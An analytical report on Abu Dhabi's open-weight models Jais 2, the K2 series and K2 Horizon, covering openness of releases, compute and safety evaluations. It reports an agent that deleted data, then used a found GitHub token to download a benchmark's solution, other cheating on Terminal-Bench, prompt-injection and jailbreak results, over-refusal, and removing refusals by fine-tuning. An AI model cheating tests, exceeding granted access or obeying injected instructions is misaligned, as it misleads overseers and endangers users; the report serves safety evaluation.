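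The new comparison applied the same criteria to every model, and Jais 2 did not stand out. The larger Jais 2 model averaged 88.7% across the three scores on this benchmark and the two other benchmarks, compared with 92.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and 88.4% for Inception's 2024 adaptation of Llama 2. The extra safety data made little difference to the average.

The other two benchmarks test recognition more than refusal, and a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it. In AraSafe, Jais 2 70B sorted about 24,000 prompts into safe and harmful and got 88.3% right. It got 90.2% right on AraTrust, which has 522 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, ethics and illegal activity.

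The English version of the system prompt tells Jais 2 to refuse help with explosives, toxic agents, weapons and cyberattacks. The Arabic version forbids any steps that could cause harm or break the law, without naming these dangers. All three benchmarks are in Arabic, so they don't show how often the model would refuse an English request. They also don't measure uplift, so a good score would not show whether the model could help an attacker if it no longer refused harmful requests.

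### What G42 keeps back

Inception published the first Jais as both a chat model and a base model, which had not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. In March 2026, its *Jais-2-Family* collection contained only chat models. Withholding a base model makes misuse slightly less convenient, but a determined user can still train the chat model to stop refusing requests.

The developers have also become less open about their training data. In 2023, Sahu and colleagues named most of their Arabic and English sources and gave the size of each. For Jais 2, Anwar and colleagues compared three English web collections and chose the third, but they call them only Corpus 1, 2 and 3, so nobody can fully reproduce their work from the description. Withholding the names was a choice, since G42 and Cerebras joined IFM in releasing K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) described as open from the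 training data onwards.

G42 can also offer a model without publishing its weights. The larger Jais 2 model is available both as downloadable weights and as a chat service on the web and on phones, which uses Cerebras hardware that produces up to 2,000 tokens a second. If G42 decided that the next Jais was too dangerous to publish, it could keep the service, add filters and still reach Arabic speakers.

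G42 has commercial reasons to want that option. MBZUAI's 2023 announcement, *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*, lists speeding up "the commercialization of AI across industries" among Inception's aims. Sahu and colleagues said they were publishing to support research and to let local organisations run a model privately. These are good reasons to publish an Arabic model of modest ability, but they don't commit G42 to publishing every model it builds.

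The Jais releases are consistent with selective publishing by a commercial developer. G42 has released weights for every generation of Jais, but it decides each time what else to release and what to require of users. It has not yet had to make these decisions for a Jais model that could do serious harm.

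## K2 before Horizon: from open weights to fully open

MBZUAI publishes much more of its work than TII or Inception. For most K2 models, it has released the training data, code and checkpoints as well as the weights. The exception is K2 Think, from September 2025, which it built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four months later, MBZUAI rebuilt K2 Think on its own model.

### What LLM360 means by fully open

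LLM360, the project under which MBZUAI publishes its fully open models, began in December 2023 as joint work by the university, the company Petuum and several American universities. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2023) compared 14 earlier open models and found that developers were disclosing less over time. GPT-J's developers had published everything on the paper's checklist in 2021, while those of Mistral and Yi published nothing on it in 2023. TII had disclosed Falcon's training settings and data mix, but not the training code, the checkpoints or data ready for training.

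The LLM360 team set a stricter standard, publishing the data, code, logs and checkpoints for every model. This includes details of how the developers filtered and ordered the data, and the extra information needed to resume training from a checkpoint. Researchers can use the data to check whether a model saw the test questions in training, which would inflate its scores, and use the checkpoints to study when an ability appears. A partial release may not be enough to reproduce a model's results. Meta disclosed the data mix for its first LLaMA model, but models trained on a public reconstruction of that mix didn't match LLaMA's results.

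The project's first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, had about 7 billion parameters each. Amber came with 360 checkpoints and CrystalCoder with 143. In *Crystal* (2024), the team promised to publish the datasets, code, "numerous intermediate checkpoints" and a complete analysis for each model released under LLM360. The promise has no exception for dangerous models, but it covers only models the team releases under LLM360, so MBZUAI could keep a model private without breaking the promise.

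### K2-65B: the first large release

The 65-billion-parameter K2-65B followed in 2024. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM360 K2* that it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests with about 35% less training compute. They trained it on 480 Nvidia A100 chips in Nvidia's cloud.

The code and weights are under Apache 2.0. The data has a separate licence, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which covers the collection but not the texts in it, so anyone who reuses the data also has to consider the original publishers' rights. For example, one sample of the training data in the paper is the copyright page of a Simon & Schuster book, which includes the words "All rights reserved".

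The team saved 380 checkpoints and had uploaded 140 of them by the time of the paper. It held back the rest for lack of storage, since each takes up more than 100 gigabytes. The release also included the data and recipes for fine-tuning, and extra checkpoints from two occasions when training went wrong, so that researchers could study the failures.

Liu, Tan and colleagues acknowledged that open models carry risks, but argued that K2-65B added none because people could already download better models, such as Llama 3. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. It was reasonable for K2-65B, but it depends on better models already being available to download. If MBZUAI trained a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, and no open model already could, the same argument would count against releasing it.

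The team also trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests. Six annotators wrote about 1,200 harmful prompts, and 54 contractors wrote another 50,000 with help from language models. The team added existing datasets and disguised versions of harmful requests. It also included nearly 34,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

After safety training, the average share of safe answers across 17 tests rose from 51.5% to 77.5%. On requests for help with cyberattacks, it rose from 3.2% to 57.3%, so the model still gave unsafe answers to more than four in ten. Because the fine-tuning data is public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training without the safety examples.

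### K2 Think and its Alibaba base

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on 9 September 2025. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *K2-Think* that they chose Qwen2.5-32B because Alibaba had not trained it for reasoning, so any improvement would come from their own methods. They thank G42 for computing power and for expertise in testing and safety.

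They first trained the model on worked solutions from another team's public dataset. They then used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and logic, where a program can check the answer.

In the complete system, one model writes a short plan for each question, K2 Think produces three answers, and another model picks the best. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the system got 68.0% right overall, compared with 67.2% for OpenAI's much larger open model GPT-OSS 120B and 80.2% for GPT-5. People who run the downloaded K2 Think weights without the other models get somewhat lower scores than the complete system.

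In their launch announcement, MBZUAI and G42 (2025) called K2 Think "fully open source", from the training data to the software for running it, but did not name a licence or mention Qwen. They had published the weights and code, and the fine-tuning data was public, but they could not publish Alibaba's training data for Qwen2.5. K2 Think was therefore not fully open by LLM360's own definition.

Before publishing the model, the team tested it on existing safety benchmarks, with 100 cases from each. It averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four areas, where a higher score means safer answers.

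| Area | Score | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.49 on physical safety |
| Staying safe through a conversation | 0.89 | 0.73 on a set of disputed conversations |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | 0.35 on keeping its instructions secret |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | 0.37 on requests with hidden triggers |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals, for example by asking it to play a character with no rules. K2 Think also scored only 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks. Cheng and colleagues published these results and said they were working to improve the version on their public website.

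The team also had a reason unrelated to safety for offering the website. Cheng and colleagues expect future K2 models to become so large that few institutions can run them, so publishing the weights would help fewer people. They call this "antithetical to our founding ethos" and say they will make as much of their work public as possible. They don't discuss whether a model could be too dangerous to publish.

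### K2-V2 and what "fully sovereign" means

In December 2025, IFM released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it trained from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. By the estimate used above for Jais 2, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, eleven times as many as for K2-65B.

In January 2026, IFM used K2-V2 as the base for a reasoning model, K2 Think V2. The team trained it in two stages of reinforcement learning, totaling about 250 steps, and published the new problems and the code. The European Open Source AI Index lists the code and models under Apache 2.0. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked the model joint first for openness with K2-V2 and Olmo 3, another fully open model.

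| Model | Release | Built on | Licence for the weights | Published besides the weights | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-65B | 2024 | trained from scratch | Apache 2.0 | data, code, logs, 140 checkpoints | 240 checkpoints |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | not named in the announcement | fine-tuning data and code | Alibaba's training data and checkpoints |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | trained from scratch | Apache 2.0 | data, code, logs, checkpoints | no major part reported |
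| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | K2-V2 | Apache 2.0 | additional data and code | no major part reported |

MBZUAI calls K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign" in the technical sense that IFM built the base model itself and chose the data for every stage of training. Sovereignty is also a political aim for Abu Dhabi. G42, Cerebras and MBZUAI announced V2 as the first K2 Think to be open "from end-to-end", which contradicts the claim at the September launch that the first version was already fully open.

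IFM could not have achieved this with Qwen, because Alibaba kept the first and largest stage of training secret. IFM would also have depended on Alibaba for each new base model. If Alibaba had stopped publishing weights, IFM would have had to keep using an old model or find another supplier.

IFM needed its own data for similar reasons. It can't remove test questions from a dataset it doesn't have, and other people can't reproduce the model unless IFM can publish the data it used.

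The word "sovereign" still overstates what IFM delivered, because much of the data came from foreign models. For *K2-V2*, IFM used a model from the French company Mistral to write questions and answers about web pages, in a dataset of roughly 950 billion words. It collected over 250 million mathematics problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solve them. It also used an Nvidia dataset with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. IFM did select and prepare all this material.

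IFM's decision to publish also matters more now that it has its own base model. Qwen2.5-32B and the main fine-tuning data were public before K2 Think came out, so another skilled team could have built something similar. Nobody else had K2-V2's weights until IFM released them. If IFM had found K2-V2 dangerous, it could have prevented the model's spread by keeping the weights private.

### K2-V2's safety tests

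The K2-V2 team tested the model on about 200 prompts from each of 72 datasets, 14,700 in total. Some prompts ask for something harmful, either directly or through a jailbreak, and the model scores by refusing. Others only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python program, and the model scores by giving a suitable answer.

K2-V2 gave the desired response to 12,702 prompts, or 86.41%. The team sorted the results into 16 types of risk. Most safety rates were above 95%, and those for chemistry and biology were above 97%. Privacy was lower, at 89.8%. On the 58 datasets used to compare the two models, K2-V2 was safer than K2 Think in every category.

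K2-V2 has serious weaknesses against jailbreaks that its overall score doesn't show. More than half of the datasets on which it scored below 80% consist of jailbreaks, and the team acknowledges that people can get around the refusals of even its strongest checkpoints. A 97% safety rate in biology is therefore not very reassuring if an attacker can rephrase the question until the model answers.

K2-V2 also refuses far too many harmless prompts. It scored only 11% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 41% on a similar set. This makes its high scores on harmful prompts less impressive, because a model can get them by refusing anything that contains an alarming word, without understanding the prompt.

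The team also compared the model's final answers with the reasoning it writes beforehand. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret unless the user already knew it. Sometimes K2-V2 withheld the password in its answer but had written it in the reasoning, which anyone running the model themselves can read.

According to MBZUAI, K2 Think V2 no longer refuses too many requests. It refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits and had a safety rate of about 98% on violence, crime and similar subjects. Its rate was only 83% on privacy and physical safety, and MBZUAI labelled the risk there "Critical". This label refers to how often the model gave unsafe answers, whereas OpenAI's Critical level refers to what a model can do. MBZUAI ran the tests before release and published the model anyway, without naming a score that would have stopped the release.

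### Willingness and ability

Like the Jais tests, these measure how readily a model answers, not how much its answers would help someone do harm. A weak model might get a very poor safety score for answering every question about nerve agents, yet be of little use to a poisoner because its chemistry is wrong. A much stronger model might refuse 99% of the same questions despite being able to answer all of them correctly.

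The refusal rate is useful for judging a model behind an API, but K2-V2's 97% refusal rate in chemistry and biology offers no protection once a user has trained the refusals away. The risk then depends on how good the model's answers are.

To find out, a developer has to test a version that doesn't refuse. It can train the refusals away, as an attacker would, and then give the model tasks with a clear result, such as breaking into a test computer. It can also run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a similar group uses ordinary tools. In an overview of the K2-65B project, the team listed "knowledge of dangerous topics" among the subjects for its analysis, but the safety results it reported, like those for K2-V2, measured how often the model answered safely.

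The ordinary benchmarks give only indirect evidence of dangerous capabilities. K2 Think scored 71% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, while GPT-5 scored 86%. On a set of programming problems, they scored 64% and 83%. MBZUAI said in January 2026 that it had not yet tuned K2 Think V2 to use tools for longer tasks, which an attack on a computer network requires. These models were probably not dangerous by the standards of the closed models of their time, but a refusal test would not have detected dangerous capabilities if they had them.

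IFM has one safeguard that would partly survive publication. It chooses its own training data, so it could leave out the most dangerous material, such as detailed methods for making a virus more infectious. A user who removed the model's refusals would still have to find that material and train the model on it. The filters the team describes for K2-V2's web data serve other purposes, such as removing duplicates, poor-quality pages and personal information.

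## K2 Horizon: the largest release so far and its safety tests

On 3 September 2026, IFM published six K2 Horizon models under Apache 2.0, with 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI intends the smallest for watches and glasses, the next two for phones and the largest for demanding business use. It calls the family the largest fully open release in the history of AI. IFM's K2 team published the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), on 16 November.

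The largest model, which IFM calls the flagship, comes much closer to the leading open models on tests of agents than earlier Abu Dhabi models did. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. IFM also tested how its models respond to harmful tasks when working as agents, and they did much worse than in ordinary conversation.

### What IFM published in September and in November

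MBZUAI announced at the launch that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methods, and Reuters reported that the release also included intermediate checkpoints. But on 4 September, IFM's download page for the flagship, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, listed the final checkpoint as released and the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code as still to come.

IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* listed the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model as already public. The 32-billion-parameter model was unfinished, and IFM released an interim version called Stage1. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, this version scored 36.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The version in the November report scored 62.6%. MBZUAI's claim of full openness was therefore premature for the flagship.

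| | Flagship, 4 September | All six models, November |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | published | published |
| Checkpoints | only the final one | 380 |
| Training data | promised | 21.6 terabytes |
| Code | training code promised | 17 repositories |
| Safety results | none on the download page | in the technical report |

By November, IFM had also published logs from 58 training runs and 23 compressed versions of the models, which need less memory.

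The 21.6 terabytes consist of five datasets for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. For the later stages, the K2 team points to the published programs that produced the data. Some of these programs use other companies' models to write examples, so running them again will produce similar but not identical data. Four of the pre-training datasets are under the Apache 2.0 licence. The fifth, a collection of web text, is under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source.

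### What the checkpoints and training code add

IFM trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen material. It then used reinforcement learning to train five copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them into a single model. Finally, it fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens, mostly records of other models doing similar tasks.

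The flagship's 68 published checkpoints show how the model changed during training, which users can't see from the final weights alone. The K2 team used similar checkpoints to investigate a fault in which the agent got stuck repeatedly trying to interrupt a program. This happened in 12.9% of its Terminal-Bench attempts before reinforcement learning and 11.6% after the merge, but the rate fell below 1% during fine-tuning.

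The team found the likely cause in the fine-tuning examples, where the agent waited 70.1% of the time when nothing had changed on the screen. The team checked 446 similar moments in the earlier training data, and the agent didn't wait in any of them. Safety researchers could use the same method to find which data taught a model to refuse a request, or why it never learned to.

IFM prepared 30 public datasets for the later stages of training, and two of them, both from Nvidia, teach safe behaviour. These two contain about 175,000 of the 16.6 million examples. As with K2-65B, a user can start from an early checkpoint and repeat the later training without the safety examples.

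This is a laborious way to get an uncensored model, because the early checkpoints are much weaker. The flagship passed 37.8% of its Terminal-Bench attempts before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after the merge and 70.2% in its final form. The last two stages took 13.3 days on IFM's machines. Most people would find it easier to train the refusals out of the final model.

IFM's reinforcement-learning software, RL360, could matter more because it can give a model new abilities. IFM published it with a sample training recipe. The model attempts a task many times in an isolated environment, a program or another model scores each attempt, and RL360 adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The user needs tasks with results that can be scored, but not examples of good answers. A hospital could use RL360 to reward correct entries in its records system, and an attacker could use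 it to reward successful break-ins on test machines.

IFM reports that the flagship's score in a simulated banking service rose from 11.0% to 24.0% after reinforcement learning on tool use. The score fell to 19.5% when IFM merged the five copies, but the merge took minutes and preserved most of what each copy had learned. A user could try to merge in a new skill the same way.

RL360 is built from components that were already public, so a skilled team could have assembled something similar without IFM. Hardware is probably a bigger obstacle. The flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes. IFM's tested set-up for running the model needs a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and training it takes considerably more hardware. Many more people can run the smaller models. A compressed version of the 36-billion-parameter model runs on an Apple desktop computer, using 26.5 gigabytes of memory.

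### Training compute

The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its active parameters, the ones it does use, number about 23.6 billion. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to active parameters, so the estimate for the two main stages of training is:

6 × 23.6 billion × 17.0 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP)

This leaves out several things:

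- The figure of 23.6 billion excludes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide from the makers of a program for running models, counts 26.67 billion active parameters with those layers, which would raise the estimate to 2.7 × 10²⁴.
- Fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens adds about 2%.
- The rule ignores the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, and IFM trained the model on texts of up to 512,000 tokens.
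- Reinforcement learning takes computing power both for the attempts and for the updates. *K2-Horizon* gives no total for either.
- IFM threw away some of its work. When training became unstable, it went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, once discarding 4,217 of the 450,000 steps.
- Other models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data for the family, which also took computing power.

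These omissions make the true figure higher, but probably not ten times higher.

K2 Horizon is IFM's largest release by number of parameters, but its flagship took less than half as much compute to train as K2-V2, which used all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. The 32-billion-parameter model in the K2 Horizon family took more compute than the flagship, about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule, because it also uses all its parameters for every token and IFM trained it on more text. The six models together took about 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

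Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times the flagship's figure and over 50 times the whole family's. The flagship's figure is about a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

This comparison makes K2 Horizon look further behind than it is, because IFM trained it partly on material written by other developers' models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote most of the tasks and demonstrations for the last stage of training, and that stage accounted for most of the flagship's gain on Terminal-Bench. A rule based on training compute counts only the compute IFM used to train on these examples, not what DeepSeek and Moonshot used to train the models that wrote them.

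### How capable the flagship is

The K2 team compared its flagship model with four other open-weight models. The flagship came first on two of the benchmarks and second on eight, usually behind GLM-5.2, which has twice as many parameters.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
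| SWE-Atlas-QnA (understanding a large program) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | no score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 38.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 39.9 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 72.8 | no score | 83.5 | 77.1 | 44.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
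| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

K2 Horizon does best at using tools and worst at science. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, it narrowly beat OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 64.8%. On CritPt, a science test, GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high as K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon also came fourth of five at both repairing software and scientific programming.

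The comparison doesn't include Kimi K3, although IFM used that model as a teacher and tested it for safety, so it doesn't show how K2 Horizon ranks among all open models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% on Terminal-Bench, well below the 79.8% scored by Qwen3.8-27B, which is in the same size class. The small models compare better. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.6%, against 29.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, the next best model of similar size.

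For cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 is the most useful comparison, because AISI had found that it matched closed models from four months earlier on separate hacking tasks. K2 Horizon is weaker than GLM-5.2 at command-line work and at repairing software, so it is probably somewhat weaker at hacking. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, which suggests that the marginal risk of publishing K2 Horizon was small. But this conclusion depends on general programming tests, and the K2 team didn't report how far its model could get in attacking a network.

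The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether its agent had cheated on Terminal-Bench. The model reviewed the 500 passing attempts and judged that 24 had exploited leaked answers or weaknesses in the test. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

In one of these attempts, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then noticed an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found the benchmark's public page there and downloaded the official solution. During training, the K2 team had also mistakenly given agents a token for IFM's private repositories, where the agents could find solutions to their tasks. Both cases are reasons to be careful about what agents can access, though neither was an attack on an outsider.

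### Safety in conversation

For the chat tests, the team used 88 English tasks from 65 existing datasets, with up to 200 questions from each. Every model in the main comparison answered the same 16,458 questions, except that the team dropped one task for K2-V2. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the final answers. It had to identify any harmful content in the answer before comparing it with the request, so that an answer couldn't pass just by opening with a warning.

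The flagship averaged 0.901 out of 1. The average includes tests of truthfulness, bias and willingness to answer harmless questions, so it doesn't mean the model refused 90% of harmful requests. On 23 general tests of harmful requests, the flagship averaged 0.976, higher than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

K2-V2 also averaged 0.901 under the new tests, but the two models have different weaknesses.

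| Area | K2 Horizon flagship | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.800 | 0.637 |
| Average of all tasks | 0.901 | 0.901 |

IFM made the new model more useful, but also easier to prompt into misbehaving. The team acknowledges this and warns against calling either model safer based on its average score. The new model still refuses too many harmless prompts, including about half of those in the two hardest sets.

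Among the direct-harm categories, the flagship did worst on requests for help with cyberattacks, scoring 0.760. These requests also led to more harmful answers than any other group in the suite. K2 Think scored 0.47 on similar requests a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because the tests used different samples and judges. The flagship scored 0.740 on prompts that asked it to play a character and 0.705 on a set of jailbreaks distilled from other attacks.

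These weaknesses were about the same at every size, so the team blames its training methods and thinks one correction could help the whole family. Refusal of plainly harmful requests fell gradually with model size, from 0.976 in the flagship to 0.873 in the smallest model.

The figures would probably be worse against a determined attacker. The K2 team asked each question on a fixed list once, while an attacker can read a refusal and rephrase the request.

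### The tests about the UAE

The team wrote four more tests about the UAE, with 200 questions in each, and reported their results separately from the average. The first, UAE Safety, consists of hostile requests involving members of the royal families, government bodies, charities and critical infrastructure. It covers 23 kinds of harm, and the model scores by refusing.

| Test | K2 Horizon | K2-V2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
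|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Safety (refusals) | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| UAE Controversial (neutrality) | 0.818 | 0.856 | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Facts about public figures, from Wikipedia | 0.922 | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.910 |
| Facts about leaders, from a private database | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.779 | 0.650 |

On UAE Safety, the flagship refused all but one of the 200 requests, while the two Chinese models each failed to refuse eight. The K2 team suggests that the Chinese models didn't recognise some requests as harmful because they lacked the local context. This is a reasonable explanation for, say, a request involving a power station that a foreign model has no information about.

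However, the test combines very different kinds of request in one score. An attack on a power station could injure people, while a hostile text about a prince might be a threat, a libel or political criticism. As a state-backed developer, IFM has an obvious interest in where the line between abuse and criticism falls, but the overall refusal rate doesn't show where IFM draws it or how the model treats each kind of request.

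UAE Controversial is a partial check on this. It consists of deliberately leading questions about UAE institutions, and the ideal response is a balanced answer instead of a refusal. The flagship refused 12% of the questions and gave a fully neutral answer to 71%. K2-V2 scored higher mainly because it refused 29.5% and refusals are scored as balanced. K2 Horizon therefore answers questions about UAE politics more often than its predecessor, but IFM and its judge model decide what counts as neutral.

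### Safety as an agent

An agent can carry out an attack that a chat model can only describe. The K2 team tested the flagship as an agent on 311 tasks from five existing benchmarks, using isolated copies of websites, file systems and other software. In 57 of the tasks, the user wanted something legitimate. The other 254 would have led to harm such as break-ins, theft of private data or deception. All four models in the comparison used the same agent program and tools.

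In 194 tasks, the user openly asked for something malicious. In another 40, the user's request was innocent, but a web page, file or tool contained hidden instructions from an attacker (prompt injection). The remaining 20 built up to a harmful request over several turns, each plausible by itself.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the full record of most tasks and rated the harm from 0 to 3. At levels 0 and 1, the agent gave nothing a user could act on. At level 2, it gave usable but incomplete help, and at level 3, it did the harmful task or a crucial part of it. People judged the multi-turn tasks.

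| Share of tasks | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request, no actionable help | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Prompt injection, no actionable help | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Several turns, no actionable help | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| All malicious tasks, no actionable help | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Legitimate task completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

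K2 Horizon gave no actionable help on 58.3% of the malicious tasks, but it gave the attacker something usable on the other 106. It did about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and clearly worse than GLM-5.2. K2 Horizon refused none of the 57 legitimate tasks, and GLM-5.2 wrongly refused only one.

The flagship model refused most reliably when a request used openly harmful wording. It fully refused 84.3% of general malicious requests, but it refused only 30.0% of malicious tasks involving files, compared with 85.0% for GLM-5.2. It refused 23.1% of requests to run malicious code, and the other models did little better. The K2 team calls this shallow safety, because the model reacts to alarming words and often misses the harm in an action.

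Prompt injection produced the worst results. The flagship fully refused only one of the 40 tasks, and 55.0% reached the highest level of harm. This puts even companies with no bad intentions at risk. If a company's agent reads email, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to copy private files, and the agent might follow them.

Some details are uncertain, though not enough to make the overall result reassuring. The team ran each task once, and several categories are so small that a single task can change the result by several percentage points. The team also warns against ranking the models by the multi-turn tasks, because results on them varied little between models.

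A larger model was not necessarily safer. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped short of actionable help on 59.1% of malicious tasks, slightly more than the flagship, but it completed only 66.7% of the legitimate ones, so some of its safety score probably reflected a lack of ability. The smallest model scored well for safety on one set of harmful web tasks, perhaps because it couldn't operate the websites.

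The K2 team concludes that the three largest models appear suitable for chat, if the organisation using them tests them itself and adds safeguards. For agents, it advises having a person approve important actions and limiting access to files and code. It says the results do not support "unattended or broad-authority agentic use" at any model size.

That is clear advice, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to follow it.

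### The missing tests of weapons uplift

The safety chapter ends by listing uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "out of scope", along with deception, persuasion and other frontier risks. The high refusal scores therefore don't show whether K2 Horizon could help someone make such a weapon after further training had removed its refusals.

K2 Horizon's scientific ability makes this omission more important than it was for earlier K2 models. The flagship scored 87.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In the 2025 comparison, K2 Think scored 71% and GPT-5 scored 86%, though the test conditions differed. Answering exam questions is also not the same as guiding someone through laboratory work. GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 scored higher than K2 Horizon, so it may add little to what people could already get from open models. An uplift test would have provided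 direct evidence of how much it helps people do such work.

Tests for weapons uplift are harder to run than the ones IFM chose. They need specialists in weapons or biology and careful handling of the results, while UAE Safety needed only 200 prompts and a judge model. This may explain why IFM tested requests about government bodies instead, but IFM gave no reason.

Of IFM's tests, the agent tests come closest to measuring dangerous ability, because an agent can be rated at the highest level of harm only if it produces something usable. But the results still depend on the model's willingness as well as its ability, and IFM didn't report results for a version trained to stop refusing.

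### Weights in September, safety results in November

MBZUAI's launch statement contains no safety results, and neither do the launch reports by Reuters and WAM (2026), the state news agency. IFM also gave none on the flagship's download page as it stood on 4 September. The technical report, published in November, included the results described above.

*K2-Horizon* doesn't date the tests, so IFM may still have run them before releasing the models. Developers often finish tests long before they write them up, and the K2 team describes a safety check as the last step in developing a model. The team also took GLM-5.2's agent results from an earlier edition of the same benchmark, so some version of that test already existed. But the bibliography shows that the team consulted the manual for its agent program on 21 September, after the launch, either for new tests or only to write the report.

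The delay affected people who used the models in the meantime. At launch, MBZUAI called the flagship "enterprise-ready" and promoted it for agentic work, and it was available for download and through hosts including Cerebras and Amazon's AWS. A company that set up an unattended agent in September had to wait until November to read that IFM's results didn't support this use, unless IFM had warned it privately.

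If tests after the launch had revealed a dangerous ability, IFM could have asked these hosts to stop offering the model, but it could not have recalled the downloaded weights.

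## Why Abu Dhabi publishes weights, and who there could stop it

Abu Dhabi's developers and their backers have given six main reasons for publishing models: open science, national prestige, recruitment, winning users, independence from foreign suppliers and good relations with Washington. Most of these suit a country trying to catch up and would matter less if one of its developers took the lead. The clearest exception is Eric Xing's belief in open science. Xing is the president of MBZUAI and founder of IFM.

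A few senior officials could probably stop a release within a day. But someone would first have to tell them that the model was dangerous, and the law that set up TII's parent body doesn't require anyone to do so.

### Open science

Xing wants people to be able to examine and improve AI, not just use it through an API. When MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, he said that such important technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it". In MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos*, he argues that universities should build large models themselves so that the public can study how it is done. He told Reuters that K2 Horizon was also meant to show regulators that an open model can perform competitively.

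Researchers do benefit from this. According to *K2-Horizon*, IFM trained four of the six models on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, and two pairs of them on identical batches of data. Researchers comparing a small model with a large one can therefore rule out the training data as the cause of any difference, which they couldn't do with the weights alone. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) also calls for fully open models, for the sake of science and society.

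Xing sees opaque systems as a danger in themselves. MBZUAI's *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university wants to defuse a tech ‘atomic bomb’* describes a health care company that tried GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found that it advised a test patient to commit suicide. Outside inspection helps with a fault like this, because nearly everyone who finds it wants it fixed, but it helps much less with a dangerous ability, which an attacker would want to find and use.

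If MBZUAI reached the frontier, a belief in open science would still be a reason to publish. Xing's objection to API-only access applies to how OpenAI handles its most capable models. His kind of openness would also make a dangerous model harder to contain. *K2-Horizon* presents the release as a complete recipe for reproducing the models, so if IFM kept a dangerous model's weights private but published its data and code, a well-funded laboratory could train something similar. To prevent that, IFM would have to withhold much of the recipe too.

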